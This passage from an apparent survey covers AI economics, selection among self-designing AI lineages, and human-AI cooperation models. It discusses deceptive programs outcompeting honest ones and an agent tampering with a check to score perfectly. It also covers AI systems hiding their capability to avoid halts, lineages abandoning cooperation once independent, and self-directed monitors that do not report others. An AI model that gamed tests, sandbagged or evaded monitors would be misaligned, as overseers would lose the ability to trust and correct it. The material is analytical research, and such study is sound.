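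Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second and that the world's computers could perform about 10^21 in early 2023. That equals 1,000 to 100,000 brains, so computing power was still very scarce compared with brainpower. He also cites an estimate that computing power could eventually reach 10^54 operations per second, more than a trillion trillion times the combined power of all human brains.

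Restrepo nevertheless concludes that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. He imagines a zone without AI, where a group of workers could keep producing what they used to. If their wages outside the zone were lower than the value of what they could produce inside it, moving them in would raise total output. But an economy that already makes the best use of its resources can't raise output by moving workers.

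Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if the economy also depends on other limited resources, because the zone would have to compete for them with the AI economy. Barnett bases his argument on exactly this problem. He uses a standard formula in which output depends on technology, labour, capital (such as factories and railways) and land:

output = technology × labour^a × capital^b × land^c, where a + b + c = 1

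The wage is what one more worker would add to output. With a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, doubling labour cuts the wage by 24% if nothing else changes, but by only 7% if capital doubles too. For wages to fall tenfold, say from $30 to $3 an hour, labour would have to grow about 300-fold if capital stayed the same, or 10 billion-fold if capital kept pace.

The first kind of fall could happen quickly. Barnett points out that the world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking. But AI systems could also help build railways and invent better technology, and he thinks this may keep wages up for many years. The second kind of fall could take a very long time, but he thinks it is hard to avoid because technology can't improve forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output per worker by about 10^129 over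 30,000 years, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Barnett also explains why AI would change Malthus's result. In an economy of human workers, wages cannot stay below subsistence, because people starve and the shortage of workers pushes wages up again. If AI systems can replace the people who starve, no shortage develops, and wages can then fall as low as the cost of running an AI system.

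He guesses, without using a model, that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence by 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125. So someone can take the argument seriously and still doubt that it will come true soon. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by Anthropic, describes much smaller changes by 2030. In its extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher, and wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, while other wages grow faster. That would be a serious loss for office workers, but their wages would stay far above subsistence.

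### What could keep people's incomes up

Customers who insist on dealing with a person could protect human workers, as could a shortage of computing power. Barnett thinks such preferences may help, along with laws that shield workers from competition. Restrepo is more sceptical, and asks whether you would insist on a human therapist if an AI system matched the best therapists in the world, knew you perfectly and was always available. In his model, a preference for people only increases the amount of computing needed to replace them, which raises the limit on wages but doesn't remove it.

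The limit disappears if customers would still choose a human however good the AI became. This may be true of priests, athletes and people hired for companionship. But if most wages have collapsed, their customers will mostly be people with income from other sources.

Income from capital would make the largest difference. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue in *Life after work* (2025) that full automation would probably make most people much better off even as their wages collapsed, because people also earn money from investments. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in this conclusion. But it follows from the models above. In Restrepo's model, the economy keeps getting richer, and nearly all the income goes to whoever owns the computers.

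But averages don't show who gains and who loses. The same fall in wages that ruins people who own nothing benefits people who own shares in AI companies. A worker who needs $3 an hour to live but can earn only $2 depends on family, charity or the state for the rest.

### Competition for land and energy

In the 1930s, the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond creature, on the same limited food. Each species thrived alone, but when Gause grew them together, one drove the other to extinction. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion. If two populations depend on the same limited resource, the one that can keep growing on less of it eventually displaces the other.

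Suppose people and AI instances share 1,200 units of energy a day, and each worker of either kind gets an equal share. A person needs 3 units, and an instance needs 2. With 100 of each, each worker gets 6 units and both populations grow. Once there are more than 400 workers, each gets less than 3 units, and the human population starts to shrink. Even if neither group attacks the other, the instances keep multiplying until there are 600 of them and no people.

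In this example, upkeep determines which group remains, and the speed of copying mostly determines how soon that happens. If an instance needed 4 units, the number of AI systems would stop growing once there were 300 workers in all. The number of people could still grow at that point, and people would slowly displace the AI systems. But real workers don't get equal shares. An instance that earns ten times as much as a person can afford ten times the upkeep, so the outcome depends on upkeep relative to earnings.

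The result also depends on both populations needing the same thing. People need food and AI systems need electricity, but they could compete for land, since much of the land that grows food could instead hold power plants and computers. In Barnett's example, people might starve because a growing number of AI systems pushes up the price of land until an ordinary person's wages no longer buy enough food.

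Property rights can prevent exclusion. If the law reserves 300 of the 1,200 units for people, 100 people can live on them indefinitely, and the AI population stops at 450. Restrepo similarly argues that even if wages fell, the total income from work, land and other scarce resources would rise. People own these resources, but the gains from land would go to landowners rather than their tenants.

Financial wealth gives weaker protection than owning the resource itself. Suppose investments, the economy and the price of land all grow by 30% a year. Somebody who spends 2% of their wealth each year still gets 28% richer, but the land they can afford shrinks by about 1.5% a year. Their share of the world's wealth halves in about 45 years, while owners who reinvest everything keep theirs. A helpful AI variant has the same disadvantage against a self-directed one. This leads to poverty only if people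 have to keep buying something whose price rises with the economy. A family that already owns the land it lives on and gets its food from could ignore the price of land.

### What happened to horses

In these models, AI could do to workers roughly what motor vehicles did to horses. The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at about 26 million in the 1910s and fell to about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull ploughs and wagons as well as ever, but they needed feed every day, whether or not they worked, and growing it took up roughly a quarter of American cropland. Once a tractor could do the work for less than it cost to keep a team of horses, farmers stopped replacing them.

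This would have been hard to predict from the effects of earlier machines. Horse numbers kept rising through the railway age, partly because horses were still needed to carry goods to and from stations. Similarly, wages have risen alongside automation for two centuries, but that may only be because there has so far been plenty of work that machines couldn't do.

But the comparison fails in several ways. Horses owned nothing, so they got none of the wealth that tractors created, and they couldn't vote to tax tractors. People also controlled their breeding and could reduce their numbers by breeding fewer foals. Human numbers don't adjust to the demand for labour in this way, and people who see their living disappear can organize. The United States has several million horses again, mostly because people enjoy them. If machines treated us as we treat horses, as Butler expected, they would keep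 only as many of us as they wanted.

### When institutions no longer need people

Property and votes protect people only if institutions continue to respect them. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues questioned whether institutions would, in an argument they called *gradual disempowerment*. They argued that states, companies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them as taxpayers, soldiers and workers. If AI systems replace people in these roles, institutions lose a reason to serve them, and people may permanently lose control without any AI system seizing power.

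*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarizes how this might happen. People lose their jobs and their part in economic decisions. AI systems produce more and more of culture, and may exploit people's psychological weaknesses. The state becomes an efficient bureaucracy that no longer involves citizens in its decisions. Each change can make the others worse, since people with less money have less influence over the laws that protect what they still have.

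Oil states offer a partial test. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, compares a government that gets its revenue from AI with one that gets it from oil. Neither depends much on taxing its citizens' work, so neither has much incentive to look after them. The paper exaggerates in claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman have spent much of their oil money on public jobs and services. But their citizens have little control over the governments that pay for these, which supports a narrower version of the argument. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and remained one, which suggests that institutions built while a government depends on its citizens' work can outlast that dependence, at least for several decades.

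Workers also supply savings, which pay for investment. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation could continue without those savings. Suppose that continuing to automate takes 100 units of investment a year, and the owners of capital and AI save 70. Workers' savings have to cover the other 30, and if automation lowers wages too quickly, workers can't save enough to do so. Once the owners save the full 100 themselves, automation has reached what Edhan and Hellman call breakaway and can continue without workers' savings.

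A further step of automation can make breakaway easier to sustain even if it reduces total output, because it shifts income from workers to owners. This shift might not show up in average pay. Edhan and Hellman find that total labour income can shrink as jobs disappear while pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. Breakaway frees automation only from its dependence on workers, so the owners who do the saving could still be human.

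*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes, accepts much of the argument about workers but not the conclusion about humanity, mainly because human owners would keep most of the surplus. If AI systems don't earn wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they do earn wages, copying will push those wages down to the cost of upkeep, so human owners will still have most of the surplus, and governments can tax the rest. This Malthusian pressure on wages benefits people, or at least those who own something, so the likely result is extreme inequality among humans. For everyone to lose power, the notes argue, AI systems would probably have to be misaligned as well. Otherwise, a few dozen leaders of powerful states and companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and could agree to stop.

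*Also very rough response*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that owning index funds or taxing AI may not be enough, and points out that owning a share of the whole economy is difficult. An ordinary index fund, for example, leaves out companies that aren't publicly traded. The reply also argues that disempowerment doesn't require misalignment in the usual sense, because people could lose influence even if AI systems did what their developers wanted and approved of.

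Jedlička criticizes the argument for a different reason, saying that it includes only feedback that makes things worse and leaves out resistance. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. In a bank run, for example, customers who believe that a bank will fail can make it fail. Similarly, fear of losing their livelihoods could lead people to organize long before AI systems could replace them, and cause a major social conflict. He calls such a break a "social singularity".

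People seem likely to resist, but strikes, one of the oldest forms of resistance, work only if employers need the workers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving much of the problem until later, because a gradual change gives people time to understand it and respond. But if people's influence comes partly from their work, that influence will shrink the longer they wait.

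## Mathematical models of AI systems that design their successors

AI systems could change much faster if they designed their own successors, which could leave people less time to respond. Lo and Zhao (2026) estimate how much faster in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. In their example, each instance chooses between two actions. Only one action succeeds in each generation, the same one for every instance, and instances that chose the other leave no copies. If all the instances in a lineage choose the same action, the lineage dies out the first time they are wrong. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if the share of its instances choosing each action matches how often that action succeeds.

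Suppose the first action used to succeed 40% of the time and now succeeds 60%, but only one instance in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already has the new mix. The table shows how long the population takes to recover 99% of the growth it lost. The times in years are based on generations of three months to a year.

| Kind of evolution | How the population adapts | Generations | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
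| Darwinian | The lineage with the right mix outgrows the other | 145 | 36 to 145 |
| Lamarckian | The other lineage also learns, closing 10% of its gap each generation, and its successors inherit the improvement | 22 | 5.5 to 22 |
| Agent-directed | Before learning, the other lineage also redesigns itself, closing up to half the gap | 6.2 | 1.5 to 6 |

Most of the delay under Darwinian selection comes from waiting for a rare lineage to become common. The first 90% of the recovery takes 125 generations, and the next 9% takes 20. Trying ten redesigns per generation and keeping the best cuts the agent-directed recovery time from 6.2 generations to 3.9.

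Lamarckian evolution would be slower in the long run than Darwinian evolution if learning closed less than about 8% of the gap per generation. Lo and Zhao assume that every redesign moves behaviour in the right direction, but an AI system could design a successor worse than itself.

### Design instead of mutation

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) allows for bad designs. It starts from a standard model of biological evolution, in which mutations are small, random and roughly reversible. Because a gene that has changed can change back, the population eventually settles into a stable mixture of types. If most of the fittest type's mutant offspring do badly, a less fit type with hardier mutants can displace it. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

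When an AI system designs its successor, the two may have little in common. There are also so many possible programs that a lineage will almost never return to an earlier one. Harris therefore represents evolution as an endless tree, in which each program branches into the successors it might design.

In this model, people control fitness by deciding how much computing power each program's successors get, but they do not control what the programs design. This is a breeder scenario, although Boudry and Friederich assumed that people choose both the survivors and the changes. In the earlier example of the Price equation, inheritance was perfect, so only the covariance between fitness and the trait mattered. With self-design, the average change between parent and offspring can matter more than the covariance.

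### The lineage exponent

A program's own fitness therefore tells us little about how its lineage will do. Let m0 be the program's own fitness, m1 the average fitness of its immediate successors, m2 the average fitness of their successors, and so on. After s generations, the lineage has grown by a factor of m0 × m1 × … × m(s−1). Harris defines its long-run growth per generation as:

lineage exponent = the limit of (m0 × m1 × … × m(s−1))^(1/s) as s increases

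This is a geometric mean over generations of the ordinary average within each generation. A lineage grows by 25% per generation if half the programs in every generation have a fitness of 2 and the other half have 0.5, but it doesn't grow in the long run if whole generations alternate between 2 and 0.5.

Suppose program A is very good at the tasks that earn computing power but bad at designing successors. Its fitness is 4, its immediate successors have a fitness of 2, and all later generations have a fitness of 1. Program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. Both lineages start with one unit of computing power.

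| Generation | Size of lineage A | Size of lineage B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 73% |
| 2 | 8 | 2.3 | 78% |
| 6 | 8 | 11.4 | 41% |
| 10 | 8 | 57.7 | 12% |
| 20 | 8 | 3,325 | 0.2% |

A's lineage exponent is 1 and B's is 1.5, so B's lineage takes over. But a company that compared them after two generations would prefer A, and if it retired B it would lose the better lineage.

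Harris proves that a descendant's lineage exponent cannot exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's exponent already accounts for its most successful branches. A new design can therefore preserve the lineage's potential or permanently lose it in that branch, but cannot increase it.

### When fitness rises

Nothing in the model so far makes fitness rise. If every program designs exactly one successor, slightly worse than itself, selection has no alternatives to act on and fitness can fall to zero. Harris acknowledges that it seems odd for an intelligent system to design a worse successor, but doing so might be a necessary step towards a much better one.

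Fitness does reach its maximum if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a *locked copy*, which has the same fitness as the program and only ever copies itself.

Suppose each successor of an unlocked program has at least a 10% chance of being locked, meaning it can only copy itself, and no program can have a fitness above 2. Once a program with a fitness of 1.9 appears, its locked copies multiply by 1.9 each generation. Unlocked programs multiply by at most 1.8, even if they all have a fitness of 2, because at least a tenth of their successors are locked. The fittest locked copies therefore take over, and average fitness approaches its upper limit. By then, nearly all the computing power is running locked programs, so self-design has almost stopped.

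A weaker condition is that every program has some chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. With the same numbers, this guarantees only that the long-run geometric mean of fitness is at least 0.2, and average fitness may keep fluctuating.

Locking may also fail if fitness has no upper limit. A new program could be so much fitter than everything before it that its successors far outnumber the existing locked copies, even if most of those successors are useless. This could happen repeatedly, so that a large part of the population is always unfit.

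### What people get from fitter systems

Harris then asks how much such a population would benefit people if a program's benefit is related to its fitness but not fully determined by it. If average benefit changes smoothly with fitness and possible harm is limited, the population's expected benefit approaches the average benefit of programs with maximum fitness.

That may be much less than people could have had. Suppose chatbots get more computing power the more people use them. Up to a fitness of 1.5, they gain users by being more helpful, but beyond that they gain users only by being harder to stop using. Fitness and benefit then rise together over most of the range, but selection pushes the population past the point where people benefit most.

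The limit on harm matters because rare disasters can outweigh ordinary benefits. If a typical program provides 1 unit of benefit, but one in a million causes a loss of 10 million units, the average benefit is −9 units. Harris shows that if harm has no limit, the expected outcome can be catastrophic even as nearly all programs approach maximum fitness.

He also considers programs that gain computing power by deceiving the people who evaluate them. Capability and deception each add to a program's fitness, and programs pass on the two traits independently. Under the locking conditions, selection maximizes both. If capability can add up to 1.5 and deception up to 0.5, the most capable honest programs multiply by 1.5 per generation and equally capable deceptive ones by 2. If the two groups start out equal in size, the honest programs make up about 5% of the total after ten generations.

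This result assumes that deception increases fitness. If Boudry is right that deception makes no difference to a deployed model's propagation, its contribution to fitness is zero. If people catch and retire deceptive systems often enough, its contribution is negative and selection favours honesty.

Harris tentatively suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of by human judgment. This would remove the reward for fooling people but, as he admits, not the reward for exploiting flaws in the test. Lo and Zhao cite an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that got a perfect score by interfering with a check instead of fixing the fault. A well-defined task may also leave out much of what people care about, which would make fitness a worse guide to benefit.

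### Selection by test score

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) examines what happens when tests determine which models have successors. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", meaning any information that influences its behaviour. Every belief has an alignment signal, which affects the model's test score, and a true value, which measures the belief's effect on the world. A deceptive belief raises the score but does harm.

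Each test question activates some of a model's beliefs, and the score is based on the average signal of those beliefs. Models with higher scores are more likely to become parents, and their children inherit all their beliefs. In some versions, mutation then replaces a few beliefs with random ones. True value has no direct effect on reproduction.

When signals and true values were unrelated, the expected share of deceptive beliefs was a quarter at the start, and the share at the end was about 35%. When the two matched perfectly, no deceptive beliefs remained. Making reproduction depend more strongly on scores mainly sped up the process and had little effect on the final result. In a version with separate clusters of benign, neutral and deceptive beliefs, drawing 10% of beliefs from the deceptive cluster left 32% deceptive at the end, although some of these came from the other clusters.

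Eicher then compared six changes with a baseline that used a fixed test and no mutation. Mutation alone raised scores the most, by 0.150, while overlapping questions raised them by 0.137. Varying how much of the range of beliefs the test covered did not significantly change scores. Neither did updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs, but this lowered true value by 0.060. When evaluators became better at recognizing good beliefs, the share of deceptive beliefs fell by 4.4 percentage points, but scores fell by 0.101.

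The sixth change combined better evaluators, changing tests and mutation. It raised true value by 0.122 and cut the share of deceptive beliefs by 8.7 points. Scores changed by −0.006, which is not statistically significant. The reported results therefore show an improvement in two of the three measures, although Eicher concludes that only this combination improved all three. Mutation alone raised scores by 0.150, so the better evaluators and changing tests seem to have cancelled that gain. Eicher did not test the three in pairs, so it is unclear how much the changing tests contributed.

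A lower score may only reflect stricter marking, so it is not necessarily a loss. It becomes a problem if customers or investors prefer a competitor's model that scored higher on an easier test.

### Searching faster for the wrong thing

A flawed evaluator is more dangerous when AI systems design their successors. Lo and Zhao consider a lineage whose evaluator rewards slightly the wrong behaviour. The lineage approaches the evaluator's target as quickly as it would have approached the right one, and it gets there sooner if it tries more redesigns. Measured performance keeps improving even though the error remains.

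Natural selection can eventually correct this, because a lineage with the right behaviour reproduces faster regardless of what the evaluator prefers, but the correction is slower when the error is small. In the earlier example, the right share for the first action was 60%. If the evaluator aims for 55%, the correct lineage gains only about 0.5% per generation on the lineage that uses 55%. Starting from one instance in 10,000, it would take roughly 1,800 generations to reach half the population, or 450 years at three months per generation. The "right" behaviour here is the one that makes a lineage grow fastest, which may not help people.

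### Completing tasks and following rules

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies the same growth model to conflicts between completing a task and following a rule. Suppose completing the task pays off in 80% of generations and following the rule in the other 20%. An instance that always completes the task succeeds 80% of the time, but a lineage of such instances dies out in the first generation where following the rule pays off. The fastest-growing lineage has 80% of its instances complete the task and 20% follow the rule, even though each instance succeeds only 68% of the time.

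This result depends on all instances sharing the same fate, as when a regulator shuts down a whole model after one kind of violation. If each customer instead judged only their own instance, the lineage would grow fastest by always completing the task. Selection for rule-following is therefore weaker when a violation has consequences for only one instance.

If developers give task completion and rule-following fixed weights, a sufficiently valuable task outweighs any rule. For example, an assistant might share a confidential document if the request seemed urgent enough. Brennan and colleagues instead consider a system that learns from how often people reward each action in each situation, a process they call socialization. In a simulation with 144 situations, this system lost about a fifteenth as much growth as the best system with fixed weights.

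Further training can undo this learning. The table shows what happens when a system learns a rule that people always want it to follow and then trains in a sandbox, a test environment that rewards only completing the task. The table assumes that an evaluator checks one instance each time the situation arises.

| Times people rewarded the rule | Sandbox exposures before half the instances break it | Exposures before the evaluator has probably seen a violation |
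|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

Giving the system a hundred times as much experience with people delays the first violation by a factor of less than ten. If the system also forgets, so that each new experience moves its behaviour a tenth of the way towards what was just rewarded, seven exposures are enough to make half the instances break the rule, however much experience they had with people.

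A built-in prohibition would still be in place after the sandbox, but the system could never learn that the prohibition was mistaken. Brennan and colleagues also ran experiments with small neural networks, and the results suggest that training targets and memory matter in these networks too. They do not claim to have shown that deployed language models work this way.

### Who sets fitness, and whether it has a limit

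Harris assumes that people control a system's fitness, because they currently control the computers. In practice, the computers often belong to companies that allocate computing power according to what a system earns, which depends on its competitors. Last year's model loses customers when a better one comes out, even though its abilities haven't changed. A locked copy would therefore lose fitness too, whereas Harris's proof requires its fitness to stay the same. Archiving old models is easy, but the result also requires somebody to keep running them and giving their copies as much computing power as before.

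Harris acknowledges that his model leaves out communication between AI systems, strategic interaction between lineages, and the merging of code. With merging, a failing lineage could recover by borrowing a better design, so a low lineage exponent would no longer doom it. Müller and his colleagues expect evolvable AI to borrow designs in this way.

An upper limit on fitness seems easier to arrange. A developer or regulator could, for example, forbid giving a program's successors more than twice the computing power it had. This could also reduce the advantage of deception, because a program that earns the maximum through capability alone gains nothing more by deceiving people. But the limit would have to apply to every developer. If one developer tripled its systems' computing power each generation while another only doubled it, the first would have about 58 times as much after ten generations,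 assuming they started equal and could obtain enough hardware. Each developer therefore has a reason to exceed the limit, even if it wants the others to respect it.

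## Game theory of cooperation between unequal parties

Developers are in a *prisoner's dilemma* when all of them would like to keep such a limit but each gains by exceeding it. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all do better if everyone cooperates than if no one does. An AI lineage and the people it deals with can be in the same position. Suppose each side can give up 2 units to provide the other with 6. The table shows what each gets from one exchange, with the AI lineage first.

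| | Humans help | Humans don't help |
|---|---|---|
| AI lineage helps | 4, 4 | −2, 6 |
| AI lineage doesn't help | 6, −2 | 0, 0 |

If humans help, the lineage gets 6 by withholding its own help and 4 by giving it. If humans don't help, the lineage gets 0 by withholding and loses 2 by helping. Humans face the same choice, so if the two sides deal only once, neither helps and both get 0.

Repetition can change this. Suppose each exchange is followed by another with probability *w*, and each side helps until the other fails to. Helping brings 4 units per exchange, or 4/(1 − w) in all, while withholding brings 6 units once and nothing afterwards. Helping is better if w is above 1/3, which is the amount a side gives up by helping (2 units) divided by the amount it receives when helped (6 units).

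### Five ways in which cooperation can evolve

*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) lists this condition with four others of similar form. In each, c is the cost to the helper and b is the benefit to the recipient.

| Mechanism | Why helping can pay | Condition | If c = 2 and b = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | The recipient probably carries the same inherited trait | r > c/b | Relatedness r above 1/3 |
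| Direct reciprocity | The recipient may help in return | w > c/b | Chance w of another exchange above 1/3 |
| Indirect reciprocity | Others hear about the help and reward it | q > c/b | Chance q of knowing a partner's reputation above 1/3 |
| Network reciprocity | Helpers form clusters and deal mostly with each other | b/c > k | Fewer than 3 neighbours (k) each |
| Group selection | Groups of helpers outgrow other groups | b/c > 1 + n/m | More than 5 groups (m), if a group has at most 10 members (n) |

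Under Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, natural selection favours helping a relative when the relative's gain, multiplied by how closely the two are related, exceeds the helper's loss. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so selection favours helping a sibling who gains more than twice what the helper loses. *Evolution of Cooperation* gives the example of worker ants, which are sterile but spread their genes by helping their mother, the queen.

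As Hendrycks argued, kinship gives AI systems a reason to help each other but not people. An instance's relatedness to a person is zero, because helping the person does not in itself make more copies of the instance's weights. Two instances with the same weights have a relatedness close to 1 if their lineage is competing with others.

Direct reciprocity looks more promising. A customer may deal with a different instance every day, but the lineage lasts, and the customer can leave it if it behaves badly. However, Nowak's condition applies when both sides have the same costs and benefits. In an unequal relationship, each side has its own condition. Suppose that helping people still costs the lineage 2 units, but their help is now worth only 1.5 units to it. The probability of another meeting would then have to exceed c/b = 1.33, which is impossible, so reciprocity cannot sustain cooperation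 however often the two sides meet.

Reputation may last longer, partly because instances are copies. One instance's behaviour is evidence about every instance with the same weights, whereas one person's cheating reveals little about other people. That raises q, unless a retrained version behaves differently or the system behaves well only when somebody is watching. But a bad reputation matters only if it harms the lineage. If AI systems came to trade mostly with each other, that would require them to avoid partners that treat people badly, and it isn't obvious why they would.

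Network reciprocity requires each party to have only a few lasting partners, but a popular chatbot has millions. Group selection could favour companies or countries in which people and AI systems help each other, but only as long as the people make their group more productive. Apart from kinship, each of these mechanisms depends on people having something to offer.

### When the stronger party can leave

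In the repeated game, with one exchange a year, suppose each side values a unit next year at 0.9 of a unit today. Permanent cooperation is worth 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 units to the AI lineage. If it stops cooperating, it gets 6 units this year, and people never help it again. At first it can earn nothing without them. But suppose it becomes able to earn *v* units a year alone, by running power stations and repairing its hardware. Ending cooperation is then worth 6 + 9*v* units.

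| Yearly earnings alone (v) | Value of cooperating | Value of breaking off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 6 |
| 2 | 40 | 24 |
| 3 | 40 | 33 |
| 3.78 | 40 | 40 |
| 4.5 | 40 | 46.5 |

Cooperation stops being an equilibrium when v, the amount the lineage could earn alone each year, passes 3.78, which is slightly less than the 4 it earns with people. More patience raises this limit only a little, to 3.98 if next year's unit is worth 0.99 of today's, and never above 4. A larger gain from breaking off lowers the limit. If the lineage could seize 20 units instead of 6, cooperation would fail once v passed 2.22.

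People could prolong the relationship by accepting less help. If the lineage halves its help, it gives up 1 unit and people receive 3. Cooperation is then worth 50 to the lineage and lasts until v reaches 4.89, but people gain only 1 unit a year instead of 4. Cooperation may also end early if everybody can foresee the year the lineage will leave. In the year before, people stop being generous because it can no longer secure future help. The same reasoning then applies to the year before that.

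### Why people don't trade with ants

All this assumes that a much more capable party eventually has little use for a weaker one, which people often illustrate by saying that we don't trade with ants. The AI researcher Katja Grace (2023) replies that ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as cleaning pipes, guarding crops or finding leaks inside walls. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar. She guesses that for $5 a day they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. In her view, we don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay. AI systems can communicate with people, so they would not face this obstacle.

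Grace concedes that at some point people may be less useful to AI systems than ants could be to us. People also need far more upkeep than ants, and a worker is worth having only if it contributes more than its upkeep. Communication doesn't necessarily lead to trade either. People communicate well enough with dogs, but mostly breed them to do what people want instead of trading with them.

One of Grace's examples shows that a deal can be good for both sides and still leave one of them badly off. She suggests that if ants could understand us, we might offer them a plate of honey in the garden in exchange for leaving the house, instead of killing them. The ants would be better off with this deal than dead, but they might have been better off still if nobody had built a house there.

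### Exchange and care

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) builds a model around the difference between bargaining and mutualism. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if talks failed, known as its *disagreement point*. Mutualism requires each side to be better off than if the other did not exist. A party that could lose land or energy to the other if talks fail may therefore accept a deal that leaves it worse off than before they met.

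In the model, people and AI systems divide one unit of resources. People get a share x, and their payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where s measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people held all the resources and s was 1, which gives a payoff of 0.63. AI raises s, so people can be as well off with less. In Mohseni's main example, s is 3, and people need one third of the resources to match their old payoff.

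The AI population gets the share that people don't, and its output is proportional to its capability. But people need a minimum share, 5% in the example, to maintain the labour, institutions and infrastructure that AI production uses. If they get less than that, AI output falls to a fraction θ of what it would otherwise be. θ therefore measures how independent AI systems are of people, from 0, where they can produce nothing without people, to 1, where they lose nothing by doing without them.

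In Mohseni's model, the AI population's payoff is a weighted average of its own output and the human payoff. Mohseni calls the weight on the human payoff "alignment" and uses "preferences" only to summarize how the systems behave. If people would be better off than before AI even with a weight of zero, the relationship is an *exchange mutualism*, because AI systems would then give people resources only to get something back. If people are better off only because the weight is above zero, it is a *care mutualism*.

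An exchange mutualism is possible only if θ is below 1 minus the share people need, or two thirds in the example. Suppose θ is 0.5, so the AI population alone produces half its potential output. If it gives people 40% of the resources, it produces 60%, and both sides gain. If θ is 0.7, giving people even a third leaves it with 67%, when it could have 70% alone. Greater capability doesn't change this comparison, because it multiplies output equally with and without people. The exchange ends when the AI population becomes independent enough that θ passes the threshold. Mohseni answers the argument from comparative advantage in the same way, saying that even if people always add something, they have to add more than the share they need.

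People can get a bad deal even when AI systems need them. As the AI side gains bargaining power, it offers less, until people get only their disagreement point (what they would have if talks failed) or the payoff from the minimum share, whichever is higher. If failed talks would leave people with half their old payoff, they end up with that half, even if AI systems depend on them completely. Mohseni illustrates this with a hypothetical transition in which AI systems' capability, independence and bargaining power all rise together. Exchange mutualism ends 27% of the way through, although AI systems stay dependent enough for a mutually beneficial deal until 63%.

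People have a second kind of leverage if they can damage AI production. If the AI population is fully independent of them, people would have to be able to destroy more than a third of its potential output to keep their old standard of living by threatening such damage. Destroying 100 units would remove half the output of an AI population that can produce 200, but only a tenth of the output of one that can produce 1,000. Mohseni doesn't count an arrangement that rests only on such threats as mutualism, because the AI population would do better without people.

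### How much care people would need

Once AI systems are independent and people can't threaten them, the only reason left for them to cooperate is that they care about people. The table applies Mohseni's formulas to the same example. A weight of 0.9 means the human payoff counts for 90% of the AI population's payoff and its own output for 10%.

| AI capability | Least weight on the human payoff under any bargain | Weight needed if the AI side has all the bargaining power |
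|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.841 | 0.901 |
| 100 | 0.981 | 0.989 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

The individual numbers depend on the units in which the model measures the two payoffs, but the rise towards 1 does not. That rise depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that as AI systems become more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to them relative to its value to people. If human productivity rose as fast as AI capability, the required weight in the last column would stop rising. If the two were equal, it would stay at 0.73.

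Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. A weight between 0.9 and 0.9999 was required in 42% of them if the value of the AI population's goal grew with capability, and in none if it didn't. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities, but they show how much the need for near-perfect alignment depends on assuming that this value grows with capability.

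In the model, people halt development before AI systems become independent if they expect the later deal to be worse than the present one. This can be wasteful, because a later deal could have benefited both sides if the AI side had been able to commit to it. Wasteful halts can become more common when the AI population cares somewhat about people, because that care improves the present deal and gives people more to lose. In one of Mohseni's examples, people halt wastefully in 65% of possible futures if the AI population gives their welfare no weight, and in 86% if the weight is 0.8. Wasteful halts disappear only once the weight passes about 0.995.

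The threat of a halt also gives AI systems a reason to hide how capable they are. Mohseni finds that highly capable systems all hide their capability if they lose little enough by hiding it and are not too common, whether or not they care about people. An AI system that hides its ability in a test is therefore not necessarily hostile, and a rule that halts development at a certain level of capability may make the tests useless.

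### When AI variants compete

So far the model has a single AI party. Mohseni then divides it into variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. A helpful variant leaves people a share of its resources, and a self-directed one leaves them nothing. Monitors detect a self-directed variant with some probability and remove part of its resources. Self-directed variants spread if:

probability of detection × fraction removed < share that helpful variants leave to people

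If helpful variants leave people 20%, and a self-directed variant loses half its resources when detected, monitors have to catch it more than 40% of the time. The required detection rate rises with the share left to people. If helpful variants left people a third, monitors would have to catch two in three. The penalty can come from a regulator, a developer who retires the model, or customers who leave.

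Using AI systems as monitors creates a tipping point, because self-directed monitors don't report anybody. Suppose the monitors would catch 80% of self-directed variants if every monitor were honest. With the other numbers as before, self-directed variants die out if they start below half of the population and take over if they start above it. A good record while self-directed variants are rare would therefore be weak evidence of what would happen after a sudden increase.

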